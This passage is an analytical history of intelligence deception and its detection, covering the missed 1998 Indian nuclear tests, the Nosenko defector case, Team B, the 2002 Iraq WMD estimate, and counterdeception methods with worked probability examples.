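In its election manifesto, Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", meaning to add them openly to India's forces. Vajpayee repeated the promise the day before he took office. During a 13-day term as prime minister in 1996, he had authorized preparations for a test, and that August he asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy took the question to mean that he favored testing. On April 2, 1998, Pakistan's prime minister warned President Clinton in writing that India was taking a giant step toward a working nuclear force.

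A CIA paper of April 13 barely mentioned the nuclear question. According to Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, it suggested that no change of policy was imminent. This assessment was more reasonable than it looks now, because all the major Indian parties wanted to keep the nuclear option open, and the BJP and its predecessor had favored an openly nuclear India for 35 years. Such a long-standing position was little help in predicting whether the party would act in a particular month. But the BJP now led the government, and the prime minister had already tried to conduct a nuclear test.

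Analysts also failed to use the last photographs. According to The Independent, "clear-cut" evidence reached Washington at midnight on Sunday, about six hours before the explosions, but the analysts responsible were not on alert. The EurAsian Times' *How American CIA Failed To Detect India's Vajpayee-Era Nuclear Test Preparations* says the analysts saw the pictures only when they came to work. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, one analyst noticed the activity at once and waited for someone to review his findings.

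The photographs embarrassed the CIA, but they would have been little use as a warning. They arrived at 9:30 a.m. Indian time, two hours after the engineers had sealed the last shaft. India had planned to detonate the bombs at 9 a.m., so the photographs would have arrived after the explosions if India had kept to its schedule.

### The Jeremiah review

Tenet gave Jeremiah about ten days to investigate. Jeremiah's report was still classified when Richelson wrote in 2006, but the CIA released a list of its recommendations and the transcript of his news conference.

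Jeremiah's main finding was that intelligence officers and policymakers had both assumed that "everybody thinks like us". American politicians often drop campaign promises once they take office, and both groups expected the BJP to do the same. They also could not see why India would give up the economic benefits of restraint. Jeremiah thought the BJP had hurried to test because its 1996 term had been brief and this one might be too.

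Jeremiah also found problems with collection. One analyst was regularly assigned to the task. American satellites took more pictures than anyone could examine, so many ended up "on the cutting room floor". Agencies didn't coordinate well enough, and countries that Washington considered rogue states took up much of their capacity. He said American human intelligence was "seriously limited" in general. Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998) relays a *New York Times* report that the CIA had failed to recruit a single spy with information on India's nuclear intentions.

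He recommended bringing in outside experts, especially after events such as the BJP's victory, and having some people argue against the prevailing view. The official post-mortem on India's 1974 test had also blamed low priority and poor communication between agencies, and Richelson calls the two assessments "strikingly similar". A 1975 follow-up had recommended ensuring that interpreters examined the photographs analysts requested.

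### Deception, thin collection or mindset?

Jeremiah divided the blame "about equal" between American failure and Indian secrecy. That fairly explains why Washington had no proof, but it may overstate how much Indian secrecy contributed to the lack of any warning, because a warning did not require proof. The Federation of American Scientists (1998) argued that analysts should have seen, without any photographs, that a test had become much more likely and that India would try to hide it.

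The American mistakes were also connected. Washington did not expect a test, so it did not assign more people to watch for one, and a small staff was easier to evade. For his review, Jeremiah put ten analysts on the problem for five days, and they began to piece together signs that something was happening. But they already knew the date and place. Jeremiah also pointed out that similar activity had gone on at Pokhran since the early 1990s, so these signs would have stood out less at the time. Better collection might have raised suspicions without settling whether India would test, as in 1995.

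The belief that India would reason as Washington did seems the most important of the three causes. Smith (1998), in *West's strategy for preserving peace on subcontinent blown apart*, quotes an official who said analysts knew the party's position but judged that it would not do something "this costly". American analysts had made much the same mistake about Khrushchev in 1962. The success of 1995 may have reinforced the belief about India. Richelson suggests that India's earlier retreats helped convince analysts it would not test.

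A warning might not have changed the outcome. Asked whether better intelligence could have stopped the tests, Jeremiah said he didn't think so.

### The price of acting on an indicator

A government that protests about what it has seen, or lets the press report it, shows the other side what to hide. But an indicator can't help prevent anything if nobody ever acts on it, so keeping it secret only makes sense if using it later will do more good.

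In a hypothetical case, satellites reveal 80% of planned tests in time to try to stop them, and showing the adversary the photographs stops half of the tests they reveal. Once the adversary has seen the photographs, satellites reveal only 20% of later tests in time. Washington has just detected one planned test and expects another later, which matters *V* times as much as the first. The table gives the expected benefit of each choice, counting the benefit of stopping the first test as 1.

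| Choice now | Benefit now | Benefit later |
|---|---|---|
| Show the photographs | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.5 × *V* = 0.1*V* |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 × *V* = 0.4*V* |
| Protest without showing them | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.5 × *V* = 0.3*V* |

Silence is better than showing the photographs only if the later test matters more than about 1.7 times as much. The last row covers a protest without evidence, which is assumed to be slightly less persuasive but to reveal less, leaving detection at 60%. Such a protest is the best choice when *V* is between 0.5 and 4.

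By this reasoning Washington was right to protest in 1995. Wisner may have shown the Indians more than he needed to, but he may have had little choice. According to Clark, he showed them the photograph when they asked why the Americans expected a test. The leak to the *New York Times* would have revealed much of the secret anyway.

The worse mistake was to keep treating a quiet test site as reassuring after India knew that satellites had exposed its preparations. The Associated Press reported that analysts were not on alert that Sunday night because recent pictures had shown nothing unusual. Jeremiah advised that once an intelligence service has given some indicators away, it has to find others. One possibility was to watch the scientists. The Nuclear Weapon Archive says that they could not bring the test forward to April partly because the daughter of Rajagopala Chidambaram, the head of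 India's atomic energy commission, was getting married on April 27, and people would have noticed if he had missed the wedding.

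## Seeing deception where there is none: from Nosenko to Iraq

American analysts learned from India's tests not to trust a quiet test site. But an analyst who expects concealment can also explain away signs that there is no real threat. In the 1960s the CIA locked up a genuine defector because it took him for a Soviet plant, and in 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq was hiding weapons it did not have.

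### A defector who arrived as predicted

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, contacted the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and agreed to spy for it. Six months earlier another KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had defected in Helsinki and predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him. Nosenko's information covered about ten operations that Golitsyn had already described, although the two men had worked in different branches. Some CIA officers concluded that the KGB had sent Nosenko to discredit Golitsyn, as Golitsyn had predicted.

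Heuer's *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), written for the CIA after he reviewed its files, explains why CIA officers were so suspicious of Nosenko. James Angleton, the head of the counterintelligence staff, believed the KGB had an agent high inside the CIA. Kim Philby and George Blake in British intelligence had turned out to be Soviet agents, as had Heinz Felfe in West Germany's service. Golitsyn and a Polish defector both said there was one in the CIA too. The Soviets had also caught two of the CIA's most important spies, Pyotr Popov in 1959 and Oleg Penkovsky in 1962.

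Angleton and his allies reasoned that the KGB would send false defectors to protect a traitor working for it. Nosenko said the KGB had caught Popov by tracking an American diplomat's letters with a powder that the diplomat's maid had put on his clothes. If true, that would explain Popov's arrest without a traitor. Officers who already believed there was a traitor took the story as a sign that Nosenko was protecting him.

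In January 1964 Nosenko returned to Geneva, asked to defect at once, and said he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had assassinated President Kennedy two months earlier. He claimed that the KGB had never interviewed Oswald during his years in the Soviet Union, which his handlers found incredible. In April the CIA confined him and began a hostile interrogation. It later moved him to a specially built unit at Camp Peary, its training base in Virginia.

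Nosenko's interrogators found enough gaps and contradictions to fill an 835-page report. He had lied about his rank and exaggerated his importance, partly to hide a poor career that his family's connections had repeatedly saved. The CIA had created other contradictions itself. Nosenko had described one Soviet recruit as a code machine repairman, but the CIA recorded the man as a mechanic, and when Nosenko corrected this, his questioners accused him of changing his story. They also expected him to know everything a deputy section chief would know, although the Russian word he used for his job was closer to "assistant".

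In October 1967 a security officer, Bruce Solie, began questioning Nosenko in a friendly way, and a year later he concluded that Nosenko was genuine. The CIA released Nosenko and hired him as a consultant in March 1969.

### Five ways to judge him

Heuer found that the two sides disagreed partly because they were using different tests of deception. He identified five.

| Test | What the analyst asks | Main weakness |
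|---|---|---|
| Motive | Did the adversary have a reason to deceive, and the means? | Shows only that deception was possible |
| Anomalies | Does the story contain gaps or contradictions? | Analysts misjudge what is normal in a foreign service and underrate accidents |
| Litmus test | Does the story agree with a source whose reliability is certain? | Fails if the certainty is misplaced |
| Cost | Would the adversary give away this much? | A large enough prize could justify almost any cost |
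| Prediction | What should happen next if this is deception? | Needs continuing activity and an analyst willing to be wrong |

Nosenko's defenders argued mainly that the Soviets would not have given up so much real intelligence to support a deception. The FBI opened at least nine new cases after Solie questioned him. Nosenko had also told the Americans where to find hidden microphones in their Moscow embassy, and they found 52, of which 47 were still working. His accusers answered all such evidence by saying that the operations he described were either already known, so he had given nothing away, or unknown, so nobody could confirm them. An internal CIA memo later found that some of the accusers' claims about how little he had provided were incorrect, and that the accusers had not consulted any of the three officers qualified to judge.

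Because the CIA used Nosenko as a litmus test for other sources, it wrongly suspected some of them too. Yuri Loginov, a KGB officer spying for the CIA, gave information that supported Nosenko, so the CIA decided he was part of the plot. It arranged his arrest in South Africa and then encouraged his return in a prisoner exchange in 1969, though he pleaded not to go. The KGB may have executed him.

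Nobody formally used the predictive test, but the theory implied that Nosenko's best leads would go nowhere and that a search would find the traitor. Several leads exposed valuable Soviet agents, but the search found nobody and damaged the careers of innocent officers. The most committed believers concluded that the plot must be even bigger. Heuer had also believed the theory, but began to doubt it as such expectations failed. He still thinks it would have been irresponsible to ignore the possibility.

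Heuer was not a neutral judge. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, published in the CIA's journal, he feared that his position in the affair would block his promotion. He also concedes that Nosenko's account of Oswald remains a mystery. But the working microphones and the exposed agents are good evidence for Nosenko, regardless of Heuer's neutrality.

### Team B and the missing submarine detector

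In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside critics, called Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic forces. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) challenged the official view that the Soviets had little chance of learning to find American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet spending on ways to find submarines without listening for them, for example by their wakes or magnetic effects. Given that effort, they wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." They suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

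A simpler explanation was that the research had not yet worked. Spending, like the many Soviet missile tests of the 1950s, shows that a government wants a capability, not that it has one. Team B's reasoning would have been unsound even if the Soviets had secretly deployed a detector, because seeing one would have confirmed the suspicion, while not seeing one led Team B to suspect that it was hidden.

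The team's conclusion was more careful than this passage. They said that the chance of Soviet success was not zero, and that nobody could forecast success without thoroughly reviewing the evidence, much of which the Navy did not share. This was a fair objection to a confident ten-year forecast. The team also had better evidence on other subjects. A source who had examined the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a figure twice the American estimate, and he could just as easily have reported one that matched it.

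Admirers, including the National Institute for Public Policy in *From the Archives* (2025), still credit Team B with exposing the habit of assuming that an adversary thinks as Americans do. Jeremiah found the same habit behind the surprise over India. Correcting this habit gives an analyst a reason to consider other Soviet motives, but no information about whether a particular weapon exists.

### Why analysts distrusted Iraq

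By 2002, Iraq had given analysts good reason to suspect it. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst writing for Brookings in January 2004, recalled watching an earlier generation of technical analysts underestimate the nuclear program that inspectors uncovered after the 1991 war. In 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted producing biological weapons. General Hussein Kamel, whose defection that summer prompted further disclosures, also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Analysts gave much more weight to his revelations about past programs than to this claim.

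American agencies learned again from India's nuclear tests in 1998 what a government could hide. UN inspectors left Iraq that December and did not return for almost four years, so analysts lost their best source just as they were learning to take concealment more seriously. According to Bruce, the agencies completed a major estimate of foreign deception in 1998, adopted a strategy against it in 2000, and expanded their training. In 2000 Godson and Wirtz used Iraq as an example of continuing deception and wrote that nobody seemed to believe it was complying with the UN.

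### The October 2002 estimate

The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. It acknowledged that analysts lacked specific information on many important points, explaining that they were seeing only part of Iraq's effort "owing to Baghdad's vigorous denial and deception efforts". It cited the discoveries made after the 1991 war as proof of how much Iraq could conceal. The lack of evidence therefore did little to reduce the analysts' confidence.

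Some agencies disagreed. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive program to build nuclear weapons. The CIA believed that the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were for uranium centrifuges, but Energy Department experts thought they were probably for rockets.

The chemical weapons judgment depended heavily on one indicator, a type of tanker truck that analysts associated with moving chemical munitions but that also had ordinary uses. Analysts saw more of these trucks at suspected sites in 2002 and inferred that activity was increasing. The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed to investigate the failure, pointed out that American satellites had also begun photographing the sites more often. More photographs would have shown more trucks even if nothing on the ground had changed.

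The main source for Iraq's supposed mobile germ laboratories was a defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had made them up. Satellite photographs of one site he described showed a wall where he said trailers drove in and out. The wall contradicted his account, but analysts treated it as further evidence of Iraqi deception. According to the commission, they suggested that it was temporary and that Iraq had put it up to deceive them.

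American intelligence also misread Iraqi efforts to comply. In 2002 American eavesdroppers intercepted an order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, which sounded like an attempt to hide chemical weapons. According to OODA Loop, a later US Joint Forces Command study found that such messages were about complying with UN inspections. An army might send that order either to hide nerve gas or to delete references to weapons it no longer had.

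In December 2002 Iraq submitted a long declaration to the UN. According to *Analysis of Iraq's Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Disclosure*, a chapter of a 2004 Senate report, CIA analysts raised only two objections to its nuclear section: Iraq had not explained the aluminum tubes and had not acknowledged trying to buy uranium from Niger. The documents describing a uranium deal were forgeries, and if Iraq had made no such attempt, an honest declaration would also have left it out.

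### What investigators found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and interviewed captured officials. It found some old chemical shells but no active stockpile. In its final report in 2004, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed almost all its chemical weapons in 1991, ended its nuclear program the same year, and abandoned its biological program by about 1996. Saddam Hussein hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended.

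The WMD Commission reported in 2005 that analysts had honestly told the president what they believed and were "simply wrong". It criticized them for shifting the burden of proof by assuming that Iraq had weapons unless evidence showed otherwise. Pollack agreed that the agencies had overestimated Iraq's programs, but said the administration had then stretched their estimates to argue for an immediate war.

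The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) compared the estimate with what investigators had found. The findings did not support the main nuclear, chemical and biological judgments. The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles exceeding the UN's range limit, which UN inspectors had been able to confirm before the war.

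### Why Iraq behaved as if it had weapons

The CIA examined its own mistake in a secret review of January 2006, *Misreading Intentions*. The National Security Archive (2012) learned of it from a footnote in the Senate report and waited almost six years for its release. The reviewers blamed "analyst liabilities", above all the failure to see events as a paranoid dictatorship would.

Iraq did deceive inspectors in 1991, when it tried to keep some of its weapons. The inspections were more intrusive than Iraqi leaders had expected, so they secretly destroyed much of what they had hidden, along with the evidence. They could not later prove that the weapons were gone. They admitted what they had concealed gradually, while trying to save face, and each admission reminded foreigners that they had lied before. An American who saw Iraq correct its story in 1995 could reasonably wonder what it was still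 hiding.

Iraqi officials had other secrets to protect. They restricted access to palaces and security offices because Saddam feared assassination and foreign spies. According to the Survey Group, he also wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought in the 1980s, to remain unsure whether he still had chemical weapons. Guards who delayed an inspector at a gate might have been hiding weapons, protecting the president or avoiding humiliation.

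Saddam also misjudged the Americans. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that he thought the CIA was far better at spying than it was. If he assumed that the Americans already knew he had no weapons of mass destruction, he would have seen less need to prove it.

An intelligence veteran told AFCEA, a defense industry association, that Iraqi officials lied to one another at every level, so establishing the truth would have been extremely hard. He was unsure that thinking more about Iraqi society would have changed the estimate. But it could at least have made the analysts less confident.

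LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread* discusses a similar possibility in Iran, which appeared to be removing traces of weapons work that American intelligence thought had stopped in 2003. A government may hide an abandoned program because admitting that it existed would be embarrassing or damaging.

### What silence can show

If an observer would expect to find no evidence whether a program is perfectly hidden or doesn't exist, then finding none has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two possibilities and doesn't favor either over the other. If an analyst also considers an imperfectly hidden program, a search that finds nothing can still count against that third possibility.

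| Possibility | Probability before the search | Chance of finding nothing | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons | 30% | 100% | 43% |
| Weapons, imperfectly hidden | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| Weapons, perfectly hidden | 30% | 100% | 43% |

After an empty search, the chance that the weapons exist falls from 70% to 57%, but the chance that they are perfectly hidden, if they exist, rises from 43% to 75%. An analyst who is sure that the weapons exist will notice only the second change and conclude that the enemy is very good at hiding things.

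An analyst who attributes missing signs to deception needs evidence of the deception itself. Inspectors had such evidence in 1991, when they caught Iraqi trucks removing nuclear equipment. In 2002 analysts mostly had a record of earlier lies. That record was a good reason to suspect that Iraq might be lying again, but they had already used it to form their initial opinion. When they used it again to explain each missing sign, they counted the same evidence many times.

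An analyst also has to say in advance what would change his mind. The estimate claimed that Iraq probably had at least 100 metric tons of chemical weapons agents, and possibly 500. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and made hundreds of visits before the invasion, some to sites that foreign intelligence agencies had suggested. They found no such stockpile. The visits could not prove that Iraq had disarmed, but repeated failures to find a stockpile at the sites analysts thought most suspicious should have made the analysts less certain.

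### The danger of dropping the suspicion

Bruce thinks American agencies have usually worried too little about deception. He studied eight major intelligence failures, including Iraq, and concluded that denial contributed to all eight and deception to six. He argues that gaps in intelligence on important targets "don't happen by accident", because capable adversaries cause them. If so, an agency that stops looking for concealment after a false alarm leaves itself open to the next real deception.

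Bruce is right that secrecy made Iraq harder to understand. Few outsiders could question its scientists or move freely, and there were no inspectors after 1998. Secrecy explains why the CIA could not establish that the weapons were gone, but not why so many analysts felt sure they existed. Some of the gaps in information that troubled analysts existed because there were no weapons to find. Bruce's eight cases are also all failures, so they cannot show how often missing information conceals a real threat.

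His warning about overreaction has better support. The traitor Angleton looked for in the 1960s was never found, and after Angleton was forced out in 1974, many CIA operations officers resisted any suggestion of large-scale Soviet deception. An editor's introduction to Heuer's essay links the rejection of Angleton to years of reluctance to suspect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985 and was not arrested until 1994.

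Bruce writes that the specialist effort against deception was probably "near comatose" within a year or two of the Iraq failure. He attributes this to its poor fit within the organization, competition from more urgent threats, and managers' belief that every analyst could do the work. The decline left fewer people trained to tell whether a suspected deception was real.

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) advises analysts not to rule out deception merely because they see no sign of it, since a skillful deceiver would leave few signs. They should keep the possibility open until they have disproved it or searched systematically and found nothing. This works only if analysts become less suspicious when a search finds nothing, which the officers holding Nosenko did not.

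## Methods for detecting deception and the evidence that they work

Analysts can follow Heuer's advice to search systematically for deception only if they know how to search. R. V. Jones, a physicist who built up Britain's scientific intelligence in the Second World War, was among the first to work out a method. William Harris coined the word for such methods, "counterdeception", in 1968 while brainstorming with Whaley, according to *Cyber Counterdeception* (2014), a chapter on detecting deception in computer networks.

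### Channels the deceiver does not control

In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at the CIA, Jones compared an intelligence service to a head that learns about the world through sight, sound, smell and touch. A deceiver has to block the true signals in every channel and send false ones that agree with one another. Jones advised observers to open as many channels as they can and to examine each more closely, since a thorough check may expose a false signal that passes a quick one.

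Statistics can provide a closer check. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004), a paper from the American research organization MITRE Corporation, explains that false data may have a normal average but vary too little, or in the wrong way. A sham radio network, for example, might send the right number of messages a week but lack the busy and quiet days of a real headquarters.

More channels help only if the adversary doesn't control them. In a hypothetical case, an analyst puts the chance of an attack in the north at 20%. An honest source would report preparations there 60% of the time if the attack is coming there and 10% of the time if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 6. One such report raises the estimate to 60%, and two independent reports raise it to 90%.

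But the enemy may control both sources. If he does, he never lets them report a real attack in the north, and when he plans to attack elsewhere, he has both report a northern attack half the time.

| What the analyst believes about the two reports | Chance of an attack in the north |
|---|---|
| Honest and independent | 90% |
| Honest, but one merely repeats the other | 60% |
| 10% chance that the enemy controls both | 58% |
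| 20% chance that the enemy controls both | 40% |
| 50% chance that the enemy controls both | 15% |

Even a 10% chance that the enemy controls the sources removes most of what the second report added. At that level of suspicion, a third report from the same group would lower the estimate from 58% to 49%. Honest sources often miss things, so three of them would all report a real attack only about 22% of the time, while sources under enemy control always agree. A third report from a source the enemy could not control would instead raise the estimate to 89%. In 1944 the Germans would have learned more about Patton's army group from one report by such a source than from another of Garbo's messages.

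It can be hard to tell whether two channels are independent. In the early 1980s, as Bruce recounts, White House staff noticed that Soviet propaganda and secret American intelligence reports were both portraying the Soviet Union as more benign than before. They suspected that the KGB was supplying both. But the reports might also have matched the propaganda because agents repeated what they read in the newspapers, or because the portrayal was partly true.

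### Looking for what doesn't fit

Whaley and Jeffrey Busby proposed searching for incongruities, on the theory that a fake always differs somewhere from the thing it imitates. Some writers credit the idea to Jones, who thought practical jokes also work by creating an incongruity. An Air Force group identified the disguised Soviet command posts at Chekhov and Sharapovo this way, by searching ten years of photographs for changes and details that did not belong.

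Evidence can also contain oddities when there is no coordinated deception. Stech and Elsässer distinguish local deception, a fault in one source or sensor, from global deception, a coordinated plan. The two can look alike. Fog and a deliberate smokescreen can produce the same blank photograph, and an agent who invents a report for money can sound just like a double agent. They argue that a coordinated deception should form a consistent pattern across different times, events and sensors, which local faults are unlikely to do.

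This distinction is useful, but the list of warning signs is too broad. It includes both missing and excess components, and both inconsistent histories and artificial consistency. An analyst who wants to find deception could find one of these signs in almost any file, as Nosenko's interrogators did. A sign is useful only if the analyst knows how often it appears in honest evidence, but analysts seldom learn which of their old files contained deceptions.

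### Checklists

The Mind Collection's blog article *Deception Detection* describes a set of checklists by Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst. The checklists cover the adversary's motive, opportunity and means, his past practices, how easily he could manipulate the sources, and how well the evidence holds up. To assess motive, opportunity and means, according to an anonymous guide on IrregularChat Wiki, also titled *Deception Detection*, an analyst asks what the source could gain by deceiving, whether it controls the flow of information, and whether it has the necessary skill and resources.

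The questions about motive and past practice show only that deception is plausible. Iraq in 2002 would have scored high on both, since it had secrets to keep, controlled access to its sites and had deceived inspectors before. Most hostile governments would too, so a high score is weak evidence that a particular report is deceptive. The questions about sources and evidence are more helpful. They would have drawn attention to how much of the story about mobile germ laboratories came from Curveball, and to the wall that stood where he said the trailers drove through.

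### Adding deception to the matrix

Heuer's best-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, forces an analyst to consider several explanations at once. The analyst lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then compares every item with every explanation. The analyst also checks whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items and states what future events would show it was wrong.

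Stech and Elsässer worry that the technique can make analysts easier to deceive. They think it encourages analysts to judge how likely an explanation is given the evidence, without considering how often the same evidence would appear if the explanation were false. In their example, an analyst detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and infers that the country is enriching uranium. (Krypton is actually a sign of reprocessing used reactor fuel, but this does not affect the argument.) Companies also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines, and a government might release some on purpose to make its neighbors think it has a weapons program.

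If krypton appears in 90% of countries with a program and 5% of those without one, detecting it raises the estimated chance of a program from 5% to 49%. If pipelines make it appear in 60% of countries without a program, the estimate rises to only about 7%. Stech and Elsässer therefore have analysts estimate both percentages for every item of evidence. They also add deception to the explanations in the table, so that analysts must ask what evidence a deceiver would produce.

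The method was tried on the Battle of Midway in June 1942. The Japanese planned to seize the island and destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to retake it. American codebreakers had worked out about 90% of the plan, and the Americans used false radio traffic to keep the Japanese thinking the carriers were in the South Pacific. The carriers were waiting near Midway and sank four Japanese carriers.

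Japanese officers had considered an ambush during their planning exercises, but they examined the possibilities one at a time and never compared them all against all the evidence. Stech and Elsässer made that comparison using a Bayesian network, a model that combines many probabilities. They initially gave an ambush a 9% chance. The evidence available in May raised it to 70%, and the evidence available by June 3 to 98%.

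The 98% is less impressive than it looks because Stech and Elsässer knew how the battle ended when they chose the evidence and assigned the probabilities. In their simpler table, nine items favored an ambush and seven counted against it, compared with eight for and nine against the response that Japan expected. That was enough to make the Japanese plan look doubtful, but far too little to make an ambush almost certain. Going from 9% to 98% requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 500, which 18 independent items could produce if each had a ratio of about 1.4. Hindsight could easily push each estimate up by that much.

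### Collecting evidence the deceiver did not expect

After 2000, the former officials and engineers who wrote about counterdeception increasingly treated it as a guide to what to collect next. Michael Bennett and Edward Waltz combined it with collection planning in a 2007 book, and Bruce quotes their view that it is "not a niche activity within intelligence". Stech and Elsässer's software sorts possible observations into those a deceiver must hide, those he might fake, and those that would be of no use to an analyst. An intelligence service can then look for what he must hide, which usually means directing collection away from what he displays.

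Surveillance at unpredictable times can make activity harder to hide. India's engineers could put their equipment back before each satellite pass because they knew the schedule. If an unpredictable flight had a 10% chance of catching the work on any one night, flights on 30 nights would have a 96% chance of catching it at least once.

A sensor the adversary doesn't know about has a similar advantage. By the early 1980s Soviet spies had revealed much about American satellites and eavesdropping, so a new interagency committee on foreign deception pressed for secret collection programs that the Soviets would not know how to evade. Such programs lose their value if their results leak, but too much secrecy can keep analysts from knowing what a sensor did or did not record, as it did with the U-2 in 1962.

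Protecting sources also helps to keep them independent. Jones warned that a source who knows too much about what his employers already believe may unconsciously shape his reports to match, or may reveal those beliefs to the enemy. The second danger is serious because deceivers need feedback to adjust their story, and a service that hides its beliefs makes this harder. The National Research Council's *A Broader Concept of Deception* (1991) describes a scheme attributed to Angleton in which a false informant feeds the victim a story while a spy inside the victim's service reports how well the deception is working.

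An analyst can also provoke the adversary into revealing information. Stech and Elsässer suggest that a realistic Japanese feint in the Coral Sea in late May 1942 might have shown that the American carriers had left. The Americans used such a test before the Battle of Midway, when they suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant the island. They had its garrison report a water shortage and soon read a Japanese message saying that "AF" was short of water.

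Sometimes the best way to test a suspicion of deception is to let a skeptic examine all the evidence. In December 1943 the American chiefs of staff suspected that the evidence for Germany's V-1 flying bomb was a German deception, meant to distract the Allies from preparing the Normandy landings. They agreed to help defend against the V-1 only if their own expert could examine the evidence. They sent H. P. Robertson, a Princeton mathematician, and Jones writes that Robertson was convinced within an hour that the threat was real. The first V-1s hit London the following June.

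### How well do people detect lies?

The largest body of evidence on detecting deception comes from laboratory experiments in which volunteers judge whether someone is lying. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies and found that people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The volunteers judged 47% of the lies and 39% of the true statements to be lies. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so a volunteer's judgment that someone is lying should raise a 20% probability that they are lying to only 23%.

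The National Research Council gives several reasons why such results may not apply outside the laboratory. The volunteers have little practice at lying, do it because an experimenter asked them to, and neither gain from it nor hurt anyone. Real deceivers may have more to lose and so show more signs of strain, or they may be better at hiding them. Many attempts to detect lies also rely on guilt showing in the voice or body, but an officer who believes he is lying for his country may feel none. In 1962 Dobrynin had no lie to conceal, because he thought he was telling the truth.

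States also deceive with photographs, radio traffic and construction sites, which offer no demeanor to judge. People's accuracy at detecting lies in the laboratory is therefore a poor estimate of how well an intelligence service would do with many sources and months to check them. The laboratory results do show that an interrogator's impression of a defector deserves little weight on its own.

### Tests of the structured methods

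Bruce writes that structured techniques have "proven" their worth in making analysis more rigorous and less biased, citing a RAND report that he helped write. The experimental evidence is weaker. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or to work without it. Those assigned to use the technique did not follow all its steps. It had mixed effects on their tendency to favor evidence for what they already believed, and may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. The experiment tested general reasoning, so it does not show whether the technique helps analysts detect deception.

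The best evidence that comparing competing explanations can help detect deception is a single case from Libya. In March 1990 a fire appeared to disable a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and American intelligence reported that the plant was out of action. An analyst who had just taken the CIA's course on deception compared the competing explanations and found that the Libyans had staged the fire. The plant still worked, but they had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tires to make smoke, and sent ambulances to suggest casualties.

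Bruce, who helped teach the first class of that course, presents this story as a success for the technique. It was, but a single case can't show how often trained analysts miss a deception or see one that isn't there. Analysts can also check a fire's consequences in several ways, which is harder to do with a government's intentions.

*Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* argues that experience in spotting physical deception may make analysts worse at spotting it in computer networks, where their usual assumptions fail. To address this, it proposes a list of extra questions for the matrix. *Cyber Counterdeception* reported finding almost no research on detecting deception by hackers, apart from work on tricks that fool computer users.

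A proper test would give analysts a mix of files, some with deceptions planted by an adversary and some without, and count false alarms as well as detections. *Cyber Counterdeception* recommends war games, which could supply such files, and notes that analysts can also reconstruct old cases. Famous cases like Midway would be unsuitable because most participants would already know the answer.

Without such tests, it is hard to say whether the deceiver or the detector usually has the advantage. Jones and Whaley favored the detector, while Scot Macdonald, a writer on propaganda, thinks that new technology generally favors the deceiver. Bruce cites a success rate of more than 90% for deceivers, but Heuer calculated that rate from Whaley's collection, which probably left out many failed deceptions.

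### The American specialists

Before the 1980s the Air Force group was the only American intelligence unit that worked solely on foreign deception. William Casey, who became director of the CIA in 1981, had read widely on the subject, and President Reagan's staff suspected that the Soviets were deceiving the agency. In 1982 the CIA created a group of fewer than ten analysts to study foreign deception, and the interagency Denial and Deception Analysis Committee followed in 1984.

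Many intelligence officers opposed the work. Some remembered the damage Angleton had done, and a few managers felt that the new specialty was a way of pandering to conservatives in the White House and Congress. At a conference in 1984, about 75 officials and experts argued over whether the Soviets had ever tried strategic deception against the United States, or were capable of it. Bruce, who wrote the conference report, sorted them into believers, non-believers and agnostics, and says few changed their minds. In 1985 the CIA began its seven-day course, and the agencies completed their first major estimate of Soviet deception in nearly 30 years.

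Most of this depended on Casey. After he left in 1987, the CIA gradually broke up the group and later dropped the course, citing a lack of interest. The specialists had few allies, since every deception they uncovered showed that a colleague had been fooled.

James Woolsey, who became director in 1993, learned that the CIA no longer taught about deception and compared the agency to a navy that did not teach its sailors to swim. A review found that the agencies had lost much of their ability to analyze deception, and in 1994 Woolsey ordered them to rebuild it. The Foreign Denial and Deception Committee replaced the old committee. Bruce, who was its executive secretary, thinks it worked much better than the old one, which had been too secretive. Congress continued to press the issue, and briefings on it had discouraged Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker of the House in 1995.

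The new committee's most lasting work was a graduate certificate program, which it sponsored from 2002 to 2015. The program began with 12 students and eventually produced more than 60 graduates a year, over 750 in all. Bruce thinks the overall effort peaked in the early 2000s and then declined.

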